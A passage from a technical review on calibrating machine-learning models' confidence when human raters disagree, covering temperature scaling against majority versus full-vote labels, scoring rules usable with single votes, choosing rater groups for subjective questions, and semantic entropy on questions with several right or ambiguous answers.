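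The table gives the ECE against sampled raters, in per cent, for one model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | No scaling | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from all votes | Temperature from one vote per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 |
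| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 |

Dirichlet calibration is more flexible than temperature scaling because it recombines the scores of all the classes and has many more parameters. It still did slightly worse when both were fitted to majority labels, with errors of 4.46% on CIFAR-10H and 11.55% on ChaosNLI. Fitting it to the full distributions reduced the errors to 1.25% and 2.57%. This comparison is the best evidence that the majority labels were the problem, since nothing else changed.

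### How much the majority label costs in practice

Fitting the temperature to majority labels lowered the error against sampled raters in all eight of Tao and colleagues' tests on real models, although they call the use of such labels a systematic failure. It raised the error only in the synthetic case, because the network there wasn't overconfident to begin with. Real classifiers usually are overconfident, so a temperature that is too low can still be better than no temperature scaling.

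Temperature scaling with all the votes also improved the Brier score more than scaling with majority labels did. On ChaosNLI, majority labels gave about nine tenths of the improvement that all the votes gave. Across the eight tests, the proportion ranged from 36% to 91% and was above half in seven. The gap looks larger in ECE because ECE measures only average overconfidence, which is what a temperature corrects. The Brier score also depends on how well the model tells one item from another, which a single temperature does little to improve.

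Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured the resulting error on a task closer to grading. Five crowd workers had rated each of 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, and the researchers used three ordered levels (mild, moderate and severe). All five workers agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers scored a model trained on majority labels by the squared distance between its probabilities and the share of workers who chose each level, a version of the Brier score. They then improved the model in steps.

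| Step | Squared distance from the workers' shares |
|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling with majority labels | 0.182 |
| A 12-number adjustment fitted to the workers' shares | 0.144 |
| Training on the workers' shares, then the same adjustment | 0.137 |
| Best possible, from a simulation | 0.069 |

The last row isn't zero because five votes are only a sample, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't match them exactly. Temperature scaling with majority labels closed half of the gap to that floor. On two other datasets, it closed 63% (irony) and 27% (abuse). A developer who has only majority labels should probably still use them to correct an overconfident model, but shouldn't tell users that a confidence of 0.8 means eight in ten people would agree.

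Accuracy against majority labels is an even worse guide. Bisharat and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they had learned from majority labels or from the workers' shares. Their accuracy was nearly the same when each severity level had equal weight, at 0.685 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.696 for the one trained on shares. But the model trained on shares was closer to the workers' judgements, with an average total variation distance of 0.233, compared with 0.318 for the other.

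### Why one vote per item can be enough

In the benchmark table above, a temperature fitted to one randomly chosen vote per item did about as well as one fitted to all the votes, with a difference of at most 0.6 percentage points in all eight tests. This seems odd, since one vote can't show that raters disagree about an item.

The explanation is that fitting a temperature doesn't require knowing the split on any particular item. If π_c is the share of raters who choose label c and f_c is the model's probability for it, the expected log score on one random vote is

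Σ π_c × (−ln f_c),

which is exactly the log score against the full distribution. Each vote is a noisy reading of that quantity, and the noise averages out over thousands of items. If 1,000 items each split 70–30, about 300 of the single votes will come from the minority, and these are enough to stop the temperature from falling too far. Majority labels would include none of them. For the image classifier in the table, the temperature was 3.17 with one vote per image, varying by about 0.04 between repeats, and 3.18 with all of them.

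A temperature is one number, so fitting it takes little information. The 12-number adjustment for bullying comments also did as well with one label per comment as with five, because the researchers estimated those numbers from the whole dataset. A method with a separate setting for each item would do worse with one label per item than with five.

The single vote has to come from a randomly chosen rater. If a dataset's one label per item is a majority verdict, or a ruling by a senior annotator who settles disputes, the minority votes are missing and the bias returns. But many datasets have one ordinary rater per item, and an evaluator who can confirm that the raters were assigned at random can use those labels as they are.

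When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues suggest estimating how much raters disagree overall from the model's uncertainty. If the model gives the majority label 80% on average, their method spreads the other 20% evenly over all the labels and fits the temperature to the result. The method did well in most tests, and on ChaosNLI it reduced the error to 4.16%. But it relies on the model's uncertainty being about as large as the raters' disagreement, which nobody can check without votes. For the other ISIC 2019 model, it produced a temperature of 3.98 when the votes supported 2.68, and the error fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%.

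None of these adjustments shows which items are contested. Bisharat and colleagues found that their model's uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying the comments that divided the workers (0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their adjustment improved the fit to the workers across the dataset, but the model's uncertainty still identified divisive comments only at chance. Predicting the split on a particular item takes a model that has learned about disagreement. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes one way to do this, in which a separate estimator predicts how a crowd would divide and the developer compares the main model's confidence with that prediction.

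### Which scores work with one vote

The same reasoning tells an evaluator which scores she can calculate from single votes. The Brier score and the log score are proper, so over many votes a model does best by stating the raters' true shares. Total variation distance rewards exaggeration when there is only one vote, however many labels there are. If a rater votes for label c, the evaluator treats that vote as a distribution with all its probability on c, and its distance from the model's forecast is 1 − f_c. The expected distance over all raters is

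1 − Σ π_c f_c.

The sum is an average of the share of raters who chose each label, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest share, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the majority label.

For the advice with 70% approval, the expected penalties are:

| Stated probability of approval | Brier score, one vote | Log score, one vote | Total variation, one vote | Total variation, true split |
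|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every column is lowest at 0.7 except total variation with one vote. Baan and colleagues' distribution error therefore isn't a proper scoring rule in the sense used by Gneiting and Raftery, whom they cite in claiming that it is.

More votes per item reduce the problem, though not smoothly. With a yes-or-no verdict, the forecast that minimises the expected distance is the median of the vote shares a panel of that size would produce. If the true approval rate is 70%, this median is 0.5 with two votes and 0.8 with five. With n votes it is always within 1/n of the true share, so with 100 votes the distortion is at most one percentage point. Baan and colleagues' results on ChaosNLI therefore hold, and their mistake matters mainly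 to people who apply the measure to datasets with three or five raters. Squared distance avoids this problem at any panel size, because sampling noise adds the same amount to every forecast's expected score.

| Score | Works with one random vote per item? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score and log score | Yes | The true shares have the lowest expected penalty |
| ECE against the sampled vote | Yes, over many items | It shows average over- or underconfidence, but not the fit to any one item |
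| Total variation distance | No | It rewards certainty about the majority label |
| Entropy error | No | One vote has zero entropy, so any doubt counts as an error |
| Ranking score | No | All the labels without a vote are tied |

An evaluator with a budget for 5,000 ratings can therefore collect one rating on each of 5,000 items if she wants to fit a temperature or compare two models by Brier score. If she wants to measure how close a model comes to the raters on individual items, she needs many ratings per item, such as 100 on each of 50 items.

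### What graded free text adds

In all of these experiments, the model and the raters classify the same fixed items by choosing labels from a short list. None of the researchers tested answers that a model had written, so an evaluator has to add several things before relying on the results for essays or advice.

An evaluator of free text needs new ratings for each model, because each model writes a different essay and raters have to grade each one. In classification, evaluators can reuse the 100 votes on a ChaosNLI pair for every model, since the sentences don't change. The finding about single votes is therefore more valuable for free text than for classification, provided it carries over to free text.

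The evaluator also needs a probability from the model for each grade. A classifier produces a score for every label, but a model that writes an essay doesn't produce scores for the grades its essay might get. The evaluator has to obtain them separately, for example with Huang and colleagues' self-evaluation, in which the model grades its own answer ten times. Temperature scaling can then adjust the resulting probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. But a grade that never came up in the ten tries has a probability of zero at any temperature, and if a rater then gives that grade, the log score is infinite. The evaluator would have to add a small probability to every grade first, or use the Brier score. This temperature is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model writes, and changing the sampling temperature would change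 the essay.

Like Huang and colleagues' ECE-M, the Brier score ignores the order of the grades. The ranked probability score accounts for the order by applying the Brier score to each cutoff, from "at least 1" to "at least 5", and adding the results. If a rater gives a 5, a model that was sure of a 4 is wrong about one cutoff and scores 1, while a model that was sure of a 1 is wrong about four and scores 4. Because each part is a Brier score, the total is still proper for a single grade.

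Finer scales also make majority labels harder to define. Even with three levels of severity, Bisharat and colleagues had to leave 1,757 of their 11,310 bullying comments out of the main study because no level had more votes than the others. With six grades and five raters, ties would probably be more common. The evaluator would still need stable ratings and have to decide whose grades to collect.

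### When a majority label is the right target

Sometimes raters disagree because some of them are wrong. Suppose ten people check whether a summary gives the same date as the article it summarises, and seven say yes. The date either matches or it doesn't, so the three who said no have probably misread something. A model's confidence should be the probability that the date matches, not the share of raters who said yes. If the raters are mostly reliable, the majority label is a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

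The share of raters who vote yes can be far from the probability that yes is correct. If each rater is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a 7 to 3 vote for yes means yes has a 97% probability of being correct, since the odds in its favour are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested aggregation methods on 39 datasets that have a reference answer for each item. The share of votes, treated as a probability, was underconfident, with an average ECE of 12%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rates and assumes the errors are independent, was overconfident, with an average ECE of 13.6%. This is probably partly because raters often make the same mistakes, and ten people misled by one confusing sentence provide much less evidence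 than ten independent readers. Even a simple temperature adjustment, fitted to items with known answers, reduced the Dawid–Skene ECE to 5.9%, so an evaluator who needs accurate probabilities should check a sample of the items against a trusted source.

A majority label is also the right target when the majority verdict is the event that matters. Suppose a forum removes a post if at least three of five moderators vote against it. A model that predicts removals should be scored on what the five decide. If 70% of all moderators would vote against a post and the forum picks five at random, it will remove the post 84% of the time, so the right forecast is 0.84.

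The choice is difficult when the evaluator doesn't know whether the dissenting raters are mistaken. In the summary example, she can show the relevant line in the article to the three raters who said no. If they change their minds, she can use the majority label. If they point out that the article gives two different dates, the question was ambiguous, and she should rewrite it or keep the split.

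## Whose judgements count on subjective and contested tasks

When an evaluator uses the split among raters as the target instead of the majority label, a model's confidence becomes a prediction of how people will judge an answer rather than the probability that it is right. Tao and colleagues define their target as the probability that a randomly selected expert would give each label. For advice or an essay, a confidence of 0.7 would then mean that a random member of a specified group has a 70% chance of accepting the answer.

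Tao and colleagues call such an expert's label the "true label". The name is misleading because the expert may be wrong and another expert may give a different label.

### Acceptance and correctness

Suppose someone in London asks why summers are warmer than winters. The model correctly answers that the Earth's axis is tilted, and adds that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. If 70 of 100 raters reject this answer because they believe summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, a random rater accepts it with probability 0.3, even though the probability that it is correct is close to 1.

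If an evaluator scored confidence in correctness against these raters' verdicts, a model that is rightly sure of the astronomy and states 0.99 would look far worse than one that states 0.3, with an expected Brier score of 0.69 compared with 0.21. Recruiting a second panel wouldn't reveal the problem, because new raters with the same misconception would reject the answer too. A developer who used predicted acceptance to choose between answers would give users the false explanation.

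On that question, the evaluator can show the raters an astronomy textbook, but moral and political questions often have no equivalent. Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal for terminally ill people, the model argues that it should, and 62% of a representative panel accept the answer. An opponent can agree that the figure is accurate and still think the answer is wrong. If acceptance falls to 48% after a scandal at a clinic, the right forecast of acceptance changes, but it would be odd to say that the answer has stopped being correct.

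Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. An evaluator can report how many people would accept an answer without taking a side, as long as she describes the number properly. She can test the claim "About 62% of adults in this country would accept this answer", but if she writes "62% confident" instead, users may read that as the probability that the answer is correct.

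### How the mix of raters sets the number

Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B would accept an answer. If w is the share of the panel that belongs to group A, the pooled acceptance rate is

w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.3.

| Panel | Pooled rate | Error for group A | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 60% | 30 points too low | 30 points too high |
| 80% A, 20% B | 78% | 12 points too low | 48 points too high |

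A model calibrated to either panel is wrong about both groups. Its error for each group is proportional to the other group's share of the panel, so the error is larger for the smaller group.

The average score partly hides this. On the even panel, a model that forecasts 0.6 for every rater has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one that is given each rater's group and forecasts 0.9 or 0.3 accordingly scores 0.15. On the 80–20 panel, the corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.11. Ignoring the groups worsens the score by 0.09 on the even panel and by only 0.06 on the 80–20 panel, even though the forecast for group B is much worse on the 80–20 panel.

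The mix can also change which of two answers looks better. A second answer that 65% of each group would accept beats the first on the even panel but loses to it on the 80–20 panel.

Researchers choose the mix in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, weights each survey response so that the pooled distribution better represents the surveyed public. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents 31,980 ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images, from raters spread roughly evenly over 30 demographic groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), which analyses image ratings with the same structure, lists two genders, five ethnicities and three generations. A plain average of such ratings gives each ethnicity about a fifth of the weight, regardless of its share of the population. This design suits comparisons between groups, but describing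 a country's views would require reweighting the ratings.

### Choosing the group

A single pooled target is the easiest option, and it works even when the system has no information about its users. It also suits decisions that apply to everyone, such as which answer a public library's chatbot should give by default. The main objection is that it hides the judgements of minorities, such as group B.

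The usual reply is that every split of the raters needs its own justification, because each one leaves fewer ratings per group. In *Whose View of Safety?*, each image has about 32 ratings, or about 16 per gender, six per ethnicity and one per combination of gender, ethnicity and generation.

Disagreement alone doesn't show how to group raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five sets of ratings from raters who gave demographic details. Agreement was low for both toxicity (an alpha of 0.27) and safety (0.24). Demographics, especially age, were strongly related to the toxicity ratings but only weakly to the safety ratings, perhaps because harm is complex to judge. Splitting the safety ratings by demographics would probably have explained little of the disagreement.

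The right way to split people into groups also depends on the question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in a large US survey, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but only about 1.5% in their confidence in banks. For two equally large groups with an overall acceptance rate of 60%, 10% corresponds to acceptance rates of roughly 75% and 45%, and 1.5% to rates of 66% and 54%. Groups A and B, at 90% and 30%, are much further apart than either pair. An evaluator could reasonably report political groups separately for answers about gender roles and pool them for answers about banks.

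It is reasonable to require a large, repeatable gap before splitting a panel, but this favours the majority by default because small groups rarely have enough ratings to show that they differ. An evaluator who suspects a difference should collect extra ratings from the smaller group, then down-weight them in any pooled figure.

With a separate target for each group, the system must also ask or guess which group a user belongs to, and a wrong guess could be worse than using the pooled figure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) builds a separate distribution of survey responses for each demographic subgroup, applying survey weights within each one. An evaluator could do the same with grades and publish the results for every group. Reporting "90% of A and 30% of B" avoids having to decide how much each group should count, so it is usually better than a pooled figure when the gap is that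 wide.

A named expert panel is the natural choice when ordinary raters are likely to be mistaken. A panel of astronomers would accept the explanation of summer. Experts are less suitable when the disagreement is about values. Cardiologists can judge whether an answer describes a drug's side effects correctly, but the patient has to judge whether a slightly longer life is worth constant fatigue. On assisted dying, a panel of palliative doctors and a panel of disability campaigners might give very different acceptance rates, so whoever picks the panel could largely determine the result. The evaluator should at least explain what makes the panel's members experts on the question being judged.

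For personal advice, the most relevant target is probably the individual user's own verdict. The man who asked about lending money to his brother has little use for the views of people who don't share his priorities. But he gives at most one verdict on each answer, and an evaluator needs many of his verdicts to check calibration. His demographic details are a poor substitute. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites a 2025 study that trained models to imitate individual raters and found that demographics alone were not enough to predict them. The 2026 paper argues that a group's average judgement is a fundamentally easier target.

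Predicting one person's acceptance also makes it easy for a system to give people answers they already believe. If the user thinks that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the system will correctly predict that he would accept this false explanation. The user's verdict is therefore a reasonable target for taste and personal priorities, but a bad one for facts.

### Whether confidence falls where people disagree

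Most models output a confidence that their own answer is correct. If this confidence were lower wherever people disagreed, an evaluator might be able to use it to roughly predict acceptance.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested whether models are less confident when human raters disagree. They used 498 written requests, each rated for politeness by five people on a scale from 1 to 25. Six models sorted the requests into politeness categories and gave a confidence for each, which the researchers correlated with the standard deviation of the five human scores. Lower confidence on disputed requests would produce a clearly negative correlation, but all six correlations were slightly positive, from 0.03 to 0.14. Only those for Claude Opus 5 (0.14) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.095) were statistically significant, and the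 second probably wouldn't remain so after correcting for six tests.

A model can be well calibrated for correctness without providing any information about human disagreement. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest median ECE of the models in the main comparison, at 0.066 across 15 labelling tasks. Its accuracy on the politeness task was almost unrelated to human disagreement (a correlation of −0.03), so good calibration did not require lower confidence on requests that divided people.

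The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of disagreement about a category. Scores of 14, 18, 20, 22 and 25 are widely spread even though every rater leans towards "polite", while scores of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 are close together but fall on both sides of the midpoint. A standard deviation calculated from five scores is also noisy, which pulls any correlation with it towards zero.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) found that confidence did fall somewhat in a study of maths grading at Khan Academy, an education charity. Three experts read conversations between students and a chatbot and judged whether each student had met a criterion, such as explaining why a step works. They agreed on 1,887 of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on the other 213. Three small models made the same decisions and stated the probability that each of their verdicts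 was right. Burleigh treated the experts' majority verdict as correct.

| Model | Average confidence, unanimous | Average confidence, split | ECE, unanimous | ECE, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.051 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.066 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.094 | 0.180 |

Confidence fell by one to eight points on the split decisions, far less than accuracy did. Gemini's accuracy, inferred from its figures, fell from about 93% to 61%. Judged against one of the three experts chosen at random, it would have been right only about 54% of the time on these decisions. A verdict on a split decision can match at most two of the three experts, so an average confidence above 0.67 is too high by that standard. All three models' averages were above 0.67.

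These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models, because Burleigh sorted the decisions by votes that the models weren't given. This is why Dawid's tests of calibration don't allow cases to be chosen by their outcomes. Suppose that, on each decision, 96.5% of qualified experts would give the same verdict. Panels of three would still split on about 10% of decisions by chance, which is the rate in the study. A model that correctly gave that verdict a probability of 0.965 each time would then look very overconfident on the split decisions. Chance probably doesn't explain all the splits, since the experts also took longer over those decisions.

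The grading criteria were fairly clear, with substantial agreement among experts on all of them, so a split often meant that the case was borderline and hard for both people and models. Politeness ratings can differ because people have different manners or use the scale differently. This may be why confidence fell a little in one study and not in the other, though the models also differed. Neither study supports using ordinary confidence to predict what share of people would accept an answer.

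### Training a model to predict disagreement

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to express uncertainty that matched the split among raters. The models labelled texts as sarcastic or not, positive or negative, and offensive or not. Three to six people had labelled each text.

Their method trains the model in two stages. The model first learns from examples that contain a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Examples with high agreement carry more weight for learning the label, and those with low agreement carry more weight for learning to explain why people might differ. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good explanations and for a small total variation distance between its probabilities and the shares of raters who chose each label.

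The table gives the average distance for one of the models, Qwen 3.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | Also trained to explain and state confidence | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Sentiment | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Offensiveness | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |

The full method was the most accurate of the three on every task, so matching the raters didn't require less accurate labels. But between 64% and 91% of the improvement in distance came from the simpler step of adding explanations and confidence to the training examples.

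Lu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between this model's probabilities and the raters' shares, but a model gets much of this correlation by picking the majority label. Suppose half of the texts divide people 90–10 and half divide them 60–40, with each label winning equally often. A model that always picks the majority label with a confidence of 0.75 would have an average distance of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.86, even though its confidence would be the same for both kinds of text. The trained model picked the majority label only about 84% of the time, so it isn't directly comparable, but neither its average distance nor its correlation shows how well it identifies the texts that divide people.

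Results on unfamiliar tasks add to this doubt. After training on offensiveness, the model's distance on sarcasm fell from 0.423 to 0.265, but the correlation barely moved, from 0.344 to 0.348. After training on sarcasm, its distance on offensiveness fell from 0.269 to 0.228, and the correlation dropped from 0.577 to 0.532. We would expect roughly this pattern if training had mostly taught the model to be less extreme. A more direct test would be to correlate the model's confidence with the level of agreement on each text.

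### Asking a model what a group thinks

A developer can also ask a model directly what share of a group would accept an answer. Researchers have mostly studied this with opinion surveys, where the model predicts how a population group answers a fixed question. How a group would grade a long free-text answer is probably harder to predict, so models will likely do worse at it than they did in these studies.

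Early results were mixed. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that models given a person's social background produced responses that correlated with those of the matching group. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between models' opinions and those of US demographic groups, even when they told the model which group to represent.

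*SimBench* (2025) reports that models predict the answers of specific groups less well than those of general populations. Scores, which compare each model with a uniform guess, fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 5.0 points for political groups. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions.

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how models misrepresent groups of people. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) finds that replacing a person's entire demographic identity in the prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and did not reliably move them towards the new group's real views. Race had the weakest effect. *When Synthetic Users Fail* finds that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers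 about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. An exaggeration of that size would turn two groups' acceptance rates of 75% and 45% into about 98% and 22%.

Models may ignore identity on most questions and exaggerate it where a familiar stereotype exists, which would make both findings true. The studies also used different models, prompts and questions, and any of these could explain the difference. Either way, a developer can't assume that naming a group in the prompt will produce that group's judgement distribution.

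How the model is asked also matters. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares two methods on 1,680 combinations of survey question and demographic group, using GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. In one, the researchers ask the model 20 times to answer as a single member of the group, then count the answers. In the other, they ask once for the percentages. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a group's split, which favours asking for the percentages. So does a 2025 finding, cited in *From Fallback to Frontline*, that models describe opinion distributions more accurately than they simulate them through role-play.

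A third method reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer option before it writes anything. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) studies cases in which these probabilities and the model's stated percentages are highest for different answers, given the same group and question. An evaluator who reports that a model is calibrated to a group's opinions therefore has to say whether she tested the probabilities or the stated percentages.

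*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) finds that simple supervised adjustments using real survey data brought models' answers closer to those of population groups across several datasets, models and ways of asking. The same approach could work for grades if a developer collected enough ratings from each group. But opinions change, and the researchers warn that such models may need recalibrating with each new wave of survey data.

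## Questions with several acceptable answers

Raters can disagree about a single answer, as the counsellors do about the advice on the brother's loan. A model's answers can also vary when raters agree about each one. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, a model might reply "camel" one time and "fennec fox" the next, and both are right.

This variety appears in the model's answer distribution, not in the grades of any one answer. Entropy measures the spread of that distribution. A model that draws evenly from ten correct animals has an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and is always right, while a model that answers "polar bear" every time has an entropy of zero and is always wrong.

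| What the model does | Answer entropy | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Names one of ten desert animals, drawn evenly | 3.3 bits | Every answer passes |
| Says "polar bear" every time | 0 | Every answer fails |
| Guesses evenly among ten authors of an obscure novel, one of them right | 3.3 bits | One answer in ten passes |
| Gives the same advice against the loan every time | 0 | 70% of counsellors approve |

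The desert animals and the guessed authors have the same entropy, but confidence should be high for the animals and low for the authors. The model gives the same loan advice every time, so sampling it repeatedly would not reveal that people disagree about that advice.

### How agreement becomes a doubt score

Many confidence methods, including the pairwise self-consistency that Huang and colleagues used, ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as doubt. The best known is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. A simple version works as follows:

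1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Another language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" go together.
3. The share of answers in group k becomes its probability, p_k.
4. The semantic entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

If nine answers name George Eliot as the author of *Middlemarch* and one names Jane Austen, the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. Ten different names would give 3.3 bits.

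This is a sensible measure of doubt when a question has one right answer, because at most one group can be right. If the model's answers fall into ten equal groups, at least nine of the ten are wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *The Illusion of Certainty* that when there is a single right answer, high entropy puts an upper bound on the probability the model gives to it.

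Low entropy is a weaker guarantee, since a model can consistently give the same wrong answer to a question. But a model that is accurate on average can't do this for many questions. Suppose a model puts at least 0.9 on its favourite answer for 80% of questions, and its average log score is 0.2. When a favourite answer with that much probability is wrong, at most 0.1 is left for all other answers, so the log score is at least −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. Mistakes can therefore make up at most 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 2.3) ≈ 11% of the model's confident answers.

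When a question has several right answers, high entropy no longer implies error. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no formula applied to the answer shares alone can solve this, because the same shares could match the true distribution exactly or be far from it. The desert animals and the guessed authors both produce ten equal groups, so any such formula gives them the same score. This is a worst-case result, so semantic entropy could still be useful on average if models' answers tend to vary more when they don't know an answer than when they know several.

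### Experiments with several right answers

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) ran an early test with *MAQA*, a set of 2,042 questions that each have several answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. They asked models to list all the answers and measured how often a method gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one (AUROC, where guessing scores 50%). They compared the results with those on separate sets of single-answer questions.

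One method estimated uncertainty from the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first word or word fragment of each answer. Averaged over six open models, its AUROC was 74.9% on general-knowledge questions with one right answer and 68.2% on those with several. As the number of right answers grew, the highest probability the models gave to a correct answer fell, but the sum of the top five stayed about the same. This suggests that the models divided a similar total probability among more answers.

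The AUROC for agreement between repeated responses fell much less, from 81.0% on questions with one right answer to 78.8% on questions with several, averaged over five models that included GPT-4. This is probably because the models had to list every right answer. A model that knows all three judges will give the same three names each time. If the question asked for just one judge, the same model could give a different name each time.

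Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Why Don't You Know?* They turned MAQA questions into 539 sets of three questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. Each set contains a question with one right answer, a question that asks for any one of several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and an ambiguous question that leaves out something essential, along the lines of "When was that building constructed?"

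They then tested 16 confidence methods on five models. They scored each method by its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as an evaluator discards the most doubtful ones. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Source of confidence | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
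|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density (closeness of the samples to the main answer) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Average similarity between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Probability the model states when asked | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when several answers were right. Correct replies received higher uncertainty scores than on single-answer questions, so they were harder to tell from mistakes. For methods that use the model's probabilities, if the model divides its probability evenly among N right answers, each gets 1/N, and the uncertainty score of a correct reply rises from 0 to log N.

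The averages hide large differences between models. For semantic entropy, the ratio rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.611 to 0.640) and hardly changed for Qwen 2.5 14B (from 0.533 to 0.530). It fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1, which were also the two most accurate models. Their ratios may have fallen because they can produce more of the right answers, so more of the variation in their output is among correct answers. If so, the problem could be worse for the stronger models available now. But GPT-4.1 made only 28 mistakes on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several answers, so its ratios are imprecise.

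Asking a model for a probability doesn't avoid the problem either. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were excellent on questions with one correct answer, with a ratio of 0.855, but the ratio fell to 0.295 on questions with several correct answers.

### Ambiguous questions

A model's measured uncertainty can be too low on an ambiguous question, because the model may settle on one reading and give the same answer every time. The MAQA experiments offer weak evidence of this. On MAQA's general-knowledge questions, the AUROC of Llama 3 8B's highest word probability was 12 points lower for questions with several answers than for questions with one. The gap was only 2 points on AmbigQA, an older dataset in which ambiguity is the reason most multiple-answer questions have more than one answer.

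Goloburda and colleagues found that models' uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions the models got wrong. A system that sends only high-uncertainty questions back to the user can therefore miss ambiguous ones. The finding doesn't establish that removing a detail from a question makes a model more certain than it was about the original.

Llama 3.1 8B responded to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions with a clarifying question, Qwen to 0.7%, and the other three models to none. However, the prompt included instructions to reply in one sentence and to "provide only the answer", which discourages clarifying questions, so these rates are poor evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversation.

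The right confidence for an ambiguous question also depends on how the evaluator grades the answer. Goloburda and colleagues count any direct answer as wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) counts an answer as right if it matches any of the listed answers. For example, it accepts both 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty levels off) for "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The paper's error predictor gave a 73.8% chance of a mistake when it used semantic entropy alone and 0.0% when it also used an estimate of the question's ambiguity.

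Under the stricter grading rule, the same answer would certainly be wrong. The user probably wants the chance that the answer fits the question he had in mind, which neither rule gives. If 60% of people who ask about Pac-Man want the total, the confidence in "256" should be about 0.6.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that adding information about ambiguity makes uncertainty scores better at predicting errors. For Qwen3 14B, an estimate of ambiguity raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. But when they used the datasets' own ambiguity labels instead of the estimate, the ratios rose only to 0.471 and 0.673. The labels should have helped at least as much if ambiguity alone explained the gain, so the estimate probably also carries other information about which answers are wrong. Adding information about ambiguity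 also helped little when the predictor already combined all six of their uncertainty measures, raising the ratio on AmbigQA from 0.555 to 0.571.

### Reference answers counted from Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues report a more severe failure, but that result depends on their definition of error. They measure error as the distance between a model's answer distribution and the true one, so they need a true distribution for every question.

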